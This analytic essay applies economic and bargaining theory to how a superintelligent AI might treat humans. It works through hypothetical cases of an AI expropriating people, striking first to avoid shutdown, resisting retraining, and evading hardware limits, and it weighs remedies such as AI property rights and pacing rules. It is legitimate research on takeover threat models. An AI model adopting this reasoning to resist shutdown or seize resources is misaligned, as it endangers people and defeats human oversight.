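A conqueror that kills its subjects or takes everything they own loses whatever they would have produced later. So even a power that fears no retaliation has a reason to leave people alive and able to work. Most of the protections described so far weaken as one actor approaches dominance. This one might not, because a ruler without rivals may still depend on other people's work for its income.

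### Bandits who settle down

The economist Mancur Olson developed the idea in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) after reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily and had no legitimate claim to rule them, yet most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army suppressed. Roving bandits steal and move on, so they lose nothing if their victims see no point in planting next year's crop. Stationary bandits rob the same people every year, so they do better by taking only part of the harvest, so that people keep farming, and by driving off other thieves.

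Olson calls a ruler's stake in its subjects' output an encompassing interest. Suppose a territory would produce 100 if nobody taxed it, and that a tax at rate *t* cuts its output to 100(1 − *t*) because people work less. The ruler collects

100*t*(1 − *t*),

which is highest when *t* is one half. People then produce 50 and the ruler takes 25, and any higher rate would bring in less. Since this ruler receives half of any extra output, it also gains by building a road whenever each pound spent adds more than two pounds to what people produce. Olson compares such rulers to ranchers, who protect and water their cattle, and contrasts them with wolves. The comparison is less comforting than it sounds, since ranchers also slaughter their cattle.

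The argument depends on how long rulers expect to stay in power. A ruler who expects to lose power within a year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's taxes on it. Olson thinks this is one reason subjects sincerely wished their kings a long life, and why hereditary succession was so common even though a king's son was hardly ever the ablest candidate. But no court can hold an absolute ruler to a promise, so people never feel entirely safe investing. Olson finds no example in history of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property.

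Feng is an awkward example of a stationary bandit, because his army moved between several provinces during the 1920s. Lawrence Lai of the University of Hong Kong uses him as a counter-example to Olson's account. The economist Tyler Cowen has a broader doubt. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), he argues that Olson treats stationary bandits as profit maximisers, which is a poor description of Stalin or Mao. Both men ruled whole countries for decades, and their policies caused famines that killed millions of the farmers who fed their states.

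Olson's partial answer is that autocrats want armies and prestige as well as palaces. Stalin's system took a larger share of output for the state than any earlier regime had. Those aims explain why Stalin took so much grain, but letting so many farmers starve still reduced later harvests. An encompassing interest protects people only if their ruler wants what they produce and understands what would reduce it. During Mao's famine, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain based on those reports. An AI system might make fewer mistakes of this kind, but there is less reason to assume it would want what people produce.

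### Selling goods that do not exist yet

Stationary bandits expect to come back for next year's harvest. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson, 2007) studies how people dealt with armed strangers who might never return. In the second half of the nineteenth century, caravans of typically 70 or 80 people travelled inland from the coast of Angola to fetch ivory, rubber and beeswax for export. They controlled the supply of guns to the interior, and they could rob a village and leave before anyone organised a pursuit. The villagers could neither move away nor arm themselves well enough to win.

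Leeson's evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers, which describe villagers who kept very little worth stealing. The villagers left the rubber and wax in the forest until a caravan paid them in advance, usually with goods they could use up quickly, such as cloth, alcohol and tobacco. They then delivered the rubber and wax over months or years.

Suppose a caravan earns 20 by staying at home, 10 by plundering a village with empty stores, and 50 by trading on credit, which pays one period later. Let *d* be the caravan's discount factor, the value today of one unit due next period, which ranges from near 0 for an impatient caravan to near 1 for a patient one. Trading on credit is worth 50*d*, so it beats staying at home if *d* is above 0.4. If the villagers had filled their stores beforehand, plunder might have brought in 80, and the caravan would have robbed them.

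Credit also gave a caravan a reason to keep its debtors alive and to stop other caravans from robbing them. Leeson's evidence for this is thin. In his main example, traders from Bihe had three caravans attacked after a business dispute, which looks more like revenge than protection of debtors.

Some villages held their wealth in livestock and slaves, which they could not leave in the forest. Their headmen demanded tribute from visiting caravans before allowing any trade. Patient caravans paid because they expected to gain more from trading, while impatient ones took what they wanted. The tribute worked like an insurance premium, since peaceful caravans helped cover the losses that violent ones caused.

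The method did little to protect people whom the caravans wanted as slaves, since they were already there to be seized, unlike rubber that had not yet been collected. Travellers rarely mentioned these credit agreements in the first half of the century, when slaves were a more important export, but often mentioned them once ivory, rubber and wax became more important.

The method also depended on the caravans leaving. In the 1890s the agents of Leopold II of Belgium wanted rubber from the Congo Free State, the neighbouring territory to the north. They stationed soldiers in the rubber districts and held women hostage until the men brought in enough. A strong power that stays can force people to collect rubber that nobody could steal while it was still in the forest.

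### Four games with a superintelligence

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) applies the arguments of Olson and Leeson to an AI far more capable than any human. The AI gives human welfare no weight. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. Thompson models four situations, each generally worse for people than the one before.

Humans start out strong enough to punish the AI. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it, and if it steals, humans can restrict its electricity, computing power or internet access. The AI would rather steal than buy, but it would rather buy than steal and be punished. It therefore buys if it expects humans to carry out their threat, which they will do only if they lose less by punishing the theft than by putting up with it. If they would lose 50 by putting up with it, the threat is credible when punishment would lose them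 20, but not when it would lose them 80, in which case the AI steals.

Thompson points out that people might sensibly tolerate some small harms, as societies tolerate some crime. An AI could exploit this by stealing a little at a time. If humans lost 10 from each theft and 20 from each punishment, responding to any single theft would leave them worse off, but they would lose 100 from ten thefts. To prevent the later thefts, they would need to punish the early ones at a loss.

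Thompson next considers an AI that is too strong for humans to punish but has equally strong rivals that control other areas. If the local AI takes everything, people move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less, but they stay if it takes a moderate amount. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which AIs compete for people by robbing them less. This market would fail if the AIs agreed to divide people up among themselves, as Poland's neighbours divided Poland. It would also do little to protect mines, farms and power stations, which cannot move.

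In the third situation, a single dominant AI controls everyone, so people have nowhere to go. The AI can still choose between taking everything at once and collecting a regular tax. Let *S* be what it gets in the first year by taking everything. Let *s* be what it gets in each later year from people who have little left and little reason to work. Let *T* be the yearly tax it can collect if it leaves them enough to keep producing. Thompson assumes that *S* is greater than *T* and that *T* is greater than *s*. With *d* now the value today of one unit due next year, taxing for ever is worth

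*T* + *dT* + *d*²*T* + … = *T*/(1 − *d*),

and stealing is worth

*S* + *ds* + *d*²*s* + … = *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*).

The AI prefers taxing, or is indifferent, if *T*/(1 − *d*) is at least *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives *T* ≥ *S* − *dS* + *ds*, which rearranges to

*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 10. Taxing is then worth at least as much as stealing if 90*d* is at least 70, which means *d* is at least about 0.78. At a *d* of 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and stealing is worth 190, so the AI leaves people with enough to keep working. At a *d* of 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and stealing is worth 110, so the AI takes everything.

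Thompson accepts that such an AI might enslave people, but argues that a patient owner would still feed, educate and heal its slaves if this raised their output. Yet many planters in the Caribbean sugar colonies of the eighteenth century worked people to death because they could cheaply buy newly captured Africans to replace them. An owner's interest in output protects a worker only if replacing them would cost more than keeping them alive.

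Thompson's final situation resembles the one Leeson studied. The AI has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims to the same zinc, so it gains nothing by sparing them for later. People respond by producing only what they need for themselves. To get more, the AI has to pay in advance, which it does if *dE* is at least *I*, where *E* is the value of the zinc after paying for it and *I* is what the AI gets by ignoring people and doing something else. Otherwise it leaves them alone, and they stay poor.

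This result depends on reversing the AI's preferences. In the taxation game, the AI gets more from robbing impoverished people than from buying zinc at the market price, while in the credit game it gets more from buying. The reversal makes sense if people can cut production so far that robbing them isn't worth the effort. But an AI that could watch them closely and threaten their families might make them produce more, as Leopold's agents did.

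Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures together: humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. This scheme only partly covers an AI that needs nothing from people. Thompson expects such an AI to have little reason to rob them but accepts that it might harm them by accident, for example through pollution. Humanity could then offer to pay it to stop, and would have more reason to do so as the harm grew worse, but the offer would fail if the AI wanted nothing that people could provide.

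### Whether an AI would be patient

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers favour training AI systems to care only about the near future, because this might make them less likely to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns that a powerful system trained this way would have more reason to take everything at once.

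But an AI that will exist for a long time may not keep its territory for long. Suppose it values next year almost as much as this one, with a *d* of 0.99, but has a 25 per cent chance each year of losing its territory. It should value next year's tax at only 0.99 × 0.75, or about 0.74, of this year's. That is below the 0.78 needed in the example, so it steals. Olson makes a similar point about wartime rulers, who have less reason to look after land that an enemy may soon hold. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI expecting to be replaced by a newer version may feel it has to act soon, even if its plan might fail.

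Thompson treats exit and patience as separate protections, but rival AIs could strengthen exit while weakening patience. People would have somewhere else to go, but each AI would be less sure of keeping what it left untouched, and so would have less reason to wait. Human attempts to regain control could weaken a sole AI's patience in the same way.

A secure AI might also take everything early because it could use the resources to grow. If it can expand its factories and data centres by 30 per cent a year, one unit of resources today becomes 1.3 units next year. A unit of tax due next year is then worth 1/1.3, or 0.77, of a unit today, which is again just too low to make taxing the better choice. In the example, an AI that could grow faster than about 29 per cent a year would prefer to take everything, even if it expected to last for ever and cared equally about every future year. Taxing would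 become more attractive as its growth eventually slowed, but by then there might be nobody left to tax.

### When the land is worth more than the tax

Patience protects people only if *T* is greater than *s*. Thompson's *s* covers what ruined people would go on producing, and it leaves out what the AI could do with their land, mines and power stations itself. Suppose it could use them to earn 40 a year. At a *d* of 0.9, taking everything is then worth

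100 + (0.9 × 40)/(1 − 0.9) = 460,

while taxing is still worth 300. The condition becomes 60*d* ≥ 70, which no *d* below 1 can satisfy. Greater patience widens the gap. At a *d* of 0.99, taking everything is worth 4,060 and taxing is worth 3,000.

Landlords in the Scottish Highlands made a similar calculation in the early nineteenth century. Sheep farmers offered the Sutherland family much higher rents than its existing tenants could pay, and between 1807 and 1821 the family's agents evicted thousands of people from the inland valleys. They moved many of them to small plots on the coast, where the family expected them to live by fishing, and others emigrated. The family had held its estate for hundreds of years and expected to keep it, so neither impatience nor insecurity explains the evictions. The law protected the tenants from murder, but their value to the landlord was not enough to keep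 them in their homes.

Olson's account allows for people who are worth too little to keep. Hunter-gatherers had little reason to take slaves, because a captive could not gather enough surplus food to justify the effort of guarding them. People's worth also depends on what the stronger side wants. European fur traders needed Native Americans alive and hunting, but settlers had no such need because they wanted farmland.

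Bengio and colleagues draw a comparable distinction from ecology. A predator would suffer if its prey died out. An invasive species often lives the same way as a native one and can replace it without losing anything. AI systems are more like the invasive species, because companies design them to do the work that people do.

An AI might take the sites with the cheapest electricity and leave people in places where their taxes were worth more to it than anything it could build there. Many people could survive under this arrangement, at least until the AI found a better use for those places.

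### Whether human work would keep its value

Thompson defends the assumption that *T* is greater than *s* by appealing to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in one day an AI data centre with its robots can produce either 1,000 engineering designs or 100 tonnes of zinc, and a human crew can produce either one design or one tonne. The AI gives up ten designs for each tonne of zinc it produces, while the crew gives up only one. Both gain if the AI makes only designs and trades the crew five of them for each tonne of zinc. On this view, a superintelligence would leave zinc production to people because its own time would be too valuable to spend on it.

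The example treats the number of data centres as fixed. If the AI could build a second one with the land and energy that support the crew, it would gain 100 tonnes a day and lose one tonne. Comparative advantage shows that trading with people is better than leaving them alone with their resources, but not that it is better than taking those resources, because the principle takes as given what each party already owns.

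Even if people keep their property, trade may pay them very little. A reply to *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay that relies partly on comparative advantage, explains that comparative advantage shows who should do which task to maximise output but does not determine what anyone will earn. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, yet about a billion people in Africa already cannot afford a healthy diet.

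Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* sets out how wages could fall that far. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace human workers in every task. The essay uses a standard model in which output is *AL*^*a* *K*^*b*, where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds:

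wage = *aAL*^(*a* − 1) *K*^*b*.

Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3. If AI workers make the labour force ten times as large and nothing else changes, the wage falls by about 60 per cent. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage still falls by about 21 per cent, because the supply of land hasn't grown. Better technology could reverse the fall, and Epoch AI thinks it might do so for many years. But Epoch AI also expects technology to approach physical limits eventually, while AI workers keep multiplying and bidding up the price of land and energy. In an economy of humans alone, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers would starve and labour would become scarce. AI workers that needed less energy than people could keep wages below that level. Epoch AI guesses there is a one-in-three chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance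 within 100.

Epoch AI stresses that people could still live well on dividends, government payments or charity. But these all depend on somebody respecting human property or choosing to be generous, and a power-seeking AI might do neither.

Horses are the usual precedent for workers who became too expensive to keep. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. *On comparative advantage and AGI* uses their decline to argue that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one. In *What about the horses*, Maxwell Tabarrok, who also wrote *AGI will not make labor worthless*, gives the best case for expecting humans to do better. He argues that engines were about equally superior to horses at every job, so horses had nothing to specialise in. AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others, so people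 can specialise in the tasks where the gap is small. People can also use new technology, as farmers used tractors, while horses could not. And since people own the AI systems, he argues, they will spend much of the new wealth on things other people make or do.

Several readers replied that engines did not beat horses equally at everything, since horses can find their own food, heal and reproduce. Engines won because factories could make them cheaply, and AI systems are even easier to produce. Training a human worker takes about 20 years, while starting another copy of an AI takes about 20 minutes. A human body also needs roughly 100 watts. If an AI could do the same work better on 10 watts, an employer would have no reason to pay for the other 90. Tabarrok admits that humans would do badly if fairly expensive robots of human-like intelligence took many of their jobs without adding much to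 technological progress or incomes, but he thinks this is unlikely.

*Learning more from horse employment history* acknowledges another weakness in the analogy with horses. Tractors did not make horses much cheaper to keep, but AI might make food, housing and medicine much cheaper for people. Wages could then fall a long way and still cover the necessities.

More detailed models find room for some human workers, but not all. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), humans who coordinate others well enough can earn more than an AI that outperforms them in every field. In one of its simulations, productive humans who coordinate badly initially outnumber skilled coordinators ten to one. As AI improves, the productive humans leave employment and the coordinators move into teams of AI workers, at lower wages than before. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will keep an advantage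 for a while in checking AI work and deciding what AI should aim for. It calls the advantage in choosing aims "strictly provisional" and predicts that checking will fall to a shrinking group of top experts.

Tabarrok may well be right about the next decade or two in an economy that people still control, but that case relies on humans owning the AI systems. The critics have the better argument about an AI that could take what it wanted. Even a well-paid worker is safe from such an AI only if the worker's output is worth more to it than the land, food and energy the worker uses.

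### Rulers who do not need their people

Governments have also sometimes stopped depending on their people's work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose control of their societies in a similar way, without any AI system trying to seize power. States have served their citizens partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The need for skilled workers and willing recruits encouraged them to provide public schools and extend political rights. As AI takes over more of the work, governments could come to depend on taxes from AI profits, and would then lose much of their reason to keep citizens educated, healthy and content.

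Kulveit and colleagues offer as evidence rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people. Their citizens take less part in politics, and their rulers can use the money to keep the loyalty of powerful families and the army. AI could make rulers even less dependent on their people. An oil-rich dictator still needs human soldiers and police, who may refuse to shoot at a crowd, while a government with automated forces would not have that worry.

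Rentier states differ widely in how they treat their people. Kuwait charges its citizens no income tax and gives most working citizens a government job, but its emir suspended parliament in 2024. In Equatorial Guinea, oil made the country one of the richest in Africa per head, but the ruling family kept much of the money and most people stayed poor. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions built while a state still needed its people can outlast that need, at least for half a century. But Norway still taxes its workers heavily, so it has never depended on oil as much as Kuwait does.

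These cases are a better guide to political rights than to physical survival. Oil wells take up little of the land that people live on, so a ruler who gains nothing from the population usually gains nothing by removing it either. In Thompson's terms, both *T* and *s* are close to zero. Data centres, power stations and robot factories could need far more space and energy. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until necessities became unaffordable, even while the economy was growing. People could then lose their farmland to a higher bidder without anyone having decided to harm them.

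## Whether agreements last when power is shifting

Humans who expected AI systems to outbid or overpower them could try to settle terms while they still had something to bargain with. Weak states have often signed treaties with strong ones for the same reason. But a stronger party may be able to reopen any deal later, and a weaker party that expects this may prefer to fight immediately.

### Why two sides fight when a deal would suit both

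War destroys lives and property, so there should almost always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. His bargaining model treats war as a lottery in which both sides suffer losses, whoever wins.

Suppose A and B are contesting a territory worth 100, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each of them 10. A expects 50 from war and B expects 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is at least as good for both as fighting. For a prize worth *V*, a probability *p* that A wins, and costs of war *a* and *b*, the acceptable shares for A run from

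*pV* − *a* to *pV* + *b*.

The gap between these limits is *a* + *b*, the amount that war would destroy.

Weakness alone does not cause war in this model. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, A's acceptable share rises to between 80 and 100, so B gets less but can still have peace. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) give the example of Carthage, which avoided war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents.

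Fearon identified three ways for bargaining to fail. The sides may disagree about who would win, the prize may be impossible to divide, or one side may be unable to promise convincingly that it will keep the deal. Robert Powell, another political scientist, later pointed out that an indivisible prize is also a problem of making believable promises. Two states could avoid a war over a holy city by tossing a coin for it, but the loser would still have reason to fight, so neither could trust the other to accept the result.

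### A promise that nobody can enforce

Promises are hardest to believe when the balance of power is about to change. Suppose a weak side and a strong side contest a prize that yields 100 in each of five periods. A single war would settle ownership for good, and each side would lose 10 by fighting it. The weak side has a 0.4 chance of winning a war now, but only a 0.05 chance from the next period on.

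Fighting now is worth (0.4 × 500) − 10, or 190, to the weak side. If it waits, it can get at most the whole 100 today. After that, the strong side could fight for the remaining 400 and expect (0.95 × 400) − 10, or 370, so it would leave the weak side at most 30. Waiting is therefore worth at most 130, so the weak side fights.

Both sides lose by fighting, though neither has misjudged its chances. The strong side expects only 290 from the war, so it would gladly take 300 and let the weak side have 200. But the weak side could collect only 100 of its 200 before the balance of power changed, and the strong side would then have no reason to hand over the rest.

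More generally, let the prize yield *V* in each of *N* periods, let the weak side's chance of winning be *p* now and *q* later, and let war cost each side *c*. Bargaining fails if

*pNV* − *c* > *V* + *q*(*N* − 1)*V* + *c*.

In the example, peace becomes possible if *q* is at least 0.2 or if power shifts more slowly. Suppose the weak side's chance falls from 0.4 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and finally 0.05. The strong side can then keep the peace by giving it 80, 60, 40, 10 and 0 in successive periods, so the weak side avoids war but ends up with nothing. In the first period, for instance, the weak side gets 80 and could still expect 110 from fighting in the second, for a total of 190, the same as it would get from fighting at once.

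In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell showed that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war. A state may attack to stop a rival's rise, strike first because doing so brings a great advantage, or fight over something that would make its owner stronger. Baliga and Sjöström call one version of the last problem "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders with cash. If wealth brings power, each payment strengthens the side that receives it and makes its next demand harder to refuse.

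### Promises made by the very strong

Todd Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* (2010) argues that weak states often defy powerful ones because great strength makes a state's promises less believable, even though it makes its threats more believable. Giving in would show that threats work on the weak state, so it has to consider what the strong state will demand next. The strong state could ease that worry by demanding less or offering something in return, but it may not realise how much reassurance the weak state needs.

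The fate of Carthage shows that the fear can be reasonable. In 149 BC Carthage tried again to avoid a war with Rome by sending 300 children of leading families as hostages and then surrendering its weapons. The Roman consuls ordered the population to leave the city and settle inland only after Carthage had disarmed. The Carthaginians refused, and Rome destroyed the city three years later.

Finland rejected Stalin's territorial demands in 1939 partly because it feared that more demands would follow, as they soon did for the Baltic states. Yet Finland made large concessions after 1944 and stayed independent, probably more because of its earlier resistance than because of any Soviet promise.

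An AI system that asked for control of one power grid would face the same suspicion. Even if it wanted nothing else, humans would have trouble telling it apart from a system that planned to ask for another grid a month later.

### United States treaties with Native nations

European settlers arrived in North America with royal charters for land that Native nations already controlled (Truth on the Market, *Raid or Trade?*). Each side had to decide whether to press its claim or abandon it. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) argued that the choice between fighting and bargaining depended on what each option would require the parties to give up. According to The American Conservative's summary, better weapons on one side made violence more likely, while clear tribal land rights made a purchase more likely.

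Anderson and McChesney counted treaties and battles by decade. Treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Anderson and McChesney connect the change with the standing army the United States established during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Until then, settlers had mostly done their own fighting, sometimes with help from a local militia, which gave them good reason to buy land instead. The army shifted most of that burden to soldiers and taxpayers. Anderson gave a blunter explanation, according to an Independent Institute review, which was that a standing army needed someone to fight.

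By Fearon's reasoning, a stronger army should mainly have brought the United States better terms. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, found this effect in the treaties, concluding that the government used its military superiority to pay less for Native land. When one side expects to lose less by fighting, fewer deals are acceptable to both sides, but some remain. The rise in battles must therefore have a further cause, and broken promises are a likely one.

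In 1868, after Lakota fighters and their allies had forced the army to abandon three forts, the United States signed a treaty reserving the Black Hills for the Lakota. An army expedition found gold there in 1874. Prospectors arrived in large numbers, the government stopped trying to keep them out, and Congress took the hills in 1877. The treaty reflected the balance of power in 1868, and nothing forced the United States to keep it once railways and settlers had changed that balance. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of compensation, which the Lakota have refused because they want the land.

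The timing of the army's growth is weaker evidence than it looks. After 1840 American expansion reached the Great Plains, where mobile, mounted peoples were harder to defeat and often had no single leader who could sign an agreement for everyone. The US population also more than doubled between 1840 and 1870, which would have increased demand for land under any military arrangement.

Counting treaties as peaceful trade is another problem. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020), which also uses economic theory, objects that relations without open war were often still coercive. A tally of treaties and battles would count as trade the 1835 treaty in which a small group of Cherokee signed away the nation's land in the southeast against the wishes of most Cherokee. Three years later, American troops forced the rest from their homes, and thousands died during the removal.

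The early decades fit the slow version of the bargaining example fairly well. Most Native nations kept signing treaties as their position worsened, and each treaty left them with less. A few leaders chose to fight before the odds got worse. The Shawnee leader Tecumseh built a confederacy to stop further land sales and fought beside the British in the War of 1812, but died in battle in 1813. After Britain made peace, the eastern nations never again had such a powerful ally. In 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with Native nations.

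Peace lasted longer around the Bay of Fundy, in what is now Canada, where French settlers known as Acadians lived alongside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century. The Acadians farmed tidal marshes they had drained, so they competed less with the Mi'kmaq for land, and they had no large army behind them. The arrangement ended in 1755, when British forces deported most of the Acadians.

### Why humans and AI might fail to reach a deal

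Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI systems and concludes that the standard obstacles to a settlement would all be unusually large. One is disagreement about who would win. If each side in the first example were 70 per cent sure of winning, each would demand at least 60 of the 100, and no division could satisfy both.

A war between humans and AI would be hard to forecast because an AI's score on a multiple-choice test does not show how likely it is to win a war, biological weapons would be useless against computers, and training can produce strategies that no developer wrote or expected. Shared uncertainty would not by itself prevent a settlement. But Goldstein expects the two sides to judge the odds differently, because AI systems may analyse evidence in their own ways and many people will assume that an AI can never be more than an obedient tool. People who are certain that humans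 would win will see no reason to bargain.

Both sides would also have reason to bluff. Baliga and Sjöström show why bluffing about strength is especially damaging. Two sides that know the balance of power and hide only how much they dislike fighting can avoid war by dividing the prize in proportion to their strength. But if they hide their strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, because a side that could get more just by claiming to be strong would always do so. The claim is therefore believable only if making it carries some risk of war.

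Power shifts would make any bargain harder to keep. Humans would be the declining side, so they would have a reason to shut AI systems down before they grew stronger, much as Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. An AI that expected this might strike first. Some compromises would also shift the balance of power. Accepting a working off-switch would weaken an AI in every later dispute, while gaining a limited right to improve itself would strengthen it.

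Goldstein still worries that a war, once begun, would be hard to limit. In an illustrative game, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side wages total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. A side therefore does better by limiting the war only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that the other will do the same. Human enemies have often gained that confidence from limits that are easy to see and apply to both sides, such as sparing each other's cities and civilians. AI systems may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare. Many of their data centres are also inside human cities, so even an attack on computers could kill many people.

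This part of the argument may be too pessimistic. AI systems would presumably value their data centres and the stored copies of themselves, and humans could offer to leave some of these alone in exchange for the safety of cities. Goldstein, borrowing an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, similarly suggests that humans could publish a "price list" matching each city to a computing cluster they would destroy if AI systems attacked that city.

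### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein recommends reducing disagreement about who would win a war through better tests of military capability, war games, research into how AI systems reach their decisions, and designs that make these systems weigh evidence as people do. Humans could make power shifts smaller by limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and stopping AI systems from improving AI. Separating civilian from military systems, giving AI physical bodies, or establishing an AI state in a place such as Antarctica would create limits that both sides could recognise in a war.

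Some of these proposals work against one another. An AI state would provide a clear border, but it would also give AI systems a base that humans could not easily switch off, causing the kind of power shift that Goldstein wants to prevent. Goldstein also suggests building AI systems with very different designs so that they find it harder to combine. That would make a joint attack less likely, but it would make it harder for any group of AI systems to keep a promise on behalf of the others. The United States had this problem when settlers ignored treaties that their government had signed.

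Goldstein also proposes bringing AI systems into democratic politics, because democracies have almost never fought one another. That record comes from human electorates, whose members may die in the wars they vote for. An AI that can copy itself could also create as many voters as it liked. Humans would have to limit its votes to avoid losing every election, and AI systems might not consider that democratic.

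### Giving AI systems property and contracts

Goldstein develops the proposal to increase trade more fully in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, written with the legal scholar Peter Salib (Salib and Goldstein, 2026). They argue that existing law pushes humans and AI towards conflict. An AI company owns its systems and can shut down or retrain any of them. It will usually want to do so if a system shares 40 per cent of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent. The system then has a reason to resist, which gives humans a stronger reason to shut it down.

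Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. Suppose each side gets 30 if both stay peaceful and 10 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 50 and the other gets 0. Attacking is then better both against a peaceful opponent (50 rather than 30) and against one that attacks (10 rather than 0).

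Threatening to punish AI systems would add little deterrence, because they would already expect humans to shut them down. A legal right not to be shut down would also do little, since humans could not convincingly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more capable, and it would make AI systems safer only by making humans less safe. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, which corporations already have.

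Salib and Goldstein rely on many small deals between humans and AIs that courts could enforce, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue. Each small deal leaves both sides slightly better off, and the prospect of many more gives each a reason to keep the other alive. The reasoning resembles Thompson's case for a patient AI that taxes people instead of robbing them.

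If future trade were worth 40 to each side in the illustration, peace would be worth 70, more than the 50 from a surprise attack. Peace would still need some trust, because a side that expected an attack would do better to attack as well. With trade worth 40, each side prefers peace if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to stay peaceful. With trade worth 25, that likelihood must be more than two-thirds. Trade worth less than 20 doesn't help at all, because a surprise attack is still worth more than peace.

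Trade between countries seems to make war less likely, but not reliably. Britain and Germany were among each other's largest trading partners in 1913, the year before they went to war. Trade with AI systems would have a further problem, because each side's gain from attacking could change quickly. If an AI became able to gain 80 from a surprise attack, the 70 from peace would no longer be enough to deter it.

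Paying AI systems in computing power could speed up that change, much as Ethelred's payments to the Danes risked strengthening them. Humans could reduce the danger by renting out the computing power while keeping control of the machines. They could also pay with things that add less to an AI's power, though a power-seeking system might not want them.

Enforcement is harder still. Corporations offer some reassurance because they pursue their own goals and mostly obey the law, but they are managed by people whom a state can jail. Courts can enforce contracts against an AI only while some government is strong enough to carry out the judgment. Salib and Goldstein accept that conflict could still happen and consider adding legal duties for AI systems. A court could enforce such duties by fining an AI that owns property. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post that builds on their game, notes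 that hardly anyone else has formally modelled how humans and such systems would interact, so the case for these rights rests on very little theory and no experience.

### Whether AI systems could bind themselves

States try to make their promises believable by exchanging hostages or asking a third power to guarantee a treaty. AI systems might have better methods, because they are programs that others might be able to inspect. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that programs that can read each other's code can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

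Each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. If both submit a program that stays peaceful when the two programs are identical and attacks otherwise, each player gets 30 under the payoffs above. A player that switched to a more aggressive program would make the other program attack too, and would get only 10.

Two copies of one AI model might manage something like this, but humans could not, because nobody can submit a person's intentions as a program. Humans would also struggle to check an AI's promise, since its decisions come from billions of numbers that researchers only partly understand. Even if humans could fully inspect one system, another copy elsewhere could be free of the deal. Better methods of commitment might therefore help AI systems form a coalition against humans more than they help humans make peace with AI.

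Physical limits are easier to check than intentions. An AI could agree to run only on chips that stop working unless people regularly authorise them, but even if it agreed in good faith, it might later become capable enough to get around the restriction. It could also let humans retrain it to want to keep the agreement. That commitment might last even as the AI grew stronger. But if humans could retrain AI systems that reliably, they would have solved much of the problem of misaligned goals and would have less need for a bargain.

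Humans would also have to make their promises believable. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes shutting down a model less final, so the model has less to lose by accepting shutdown. The promise is easier to believe because it costs Anthropic little to keep, but it would not bind a new owner or a government that ordered the weights destroyed.

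### Slowing the shift

If commitments remain unreliable, humans could try to slow the change in power that makes them necessary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines legislation to do this. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement or understanding. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the research organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

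A waiting period delays progress by less than its length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research 20 per cent faster than its predecessor, a 90-day wait delays progress by only 15 days. If the new model makes research ten times faster, the same wait delays progress by 81 days. A waiting period would therefore cause the most delay when power was shifting fastest, which is when bargaining is most likely to fail.

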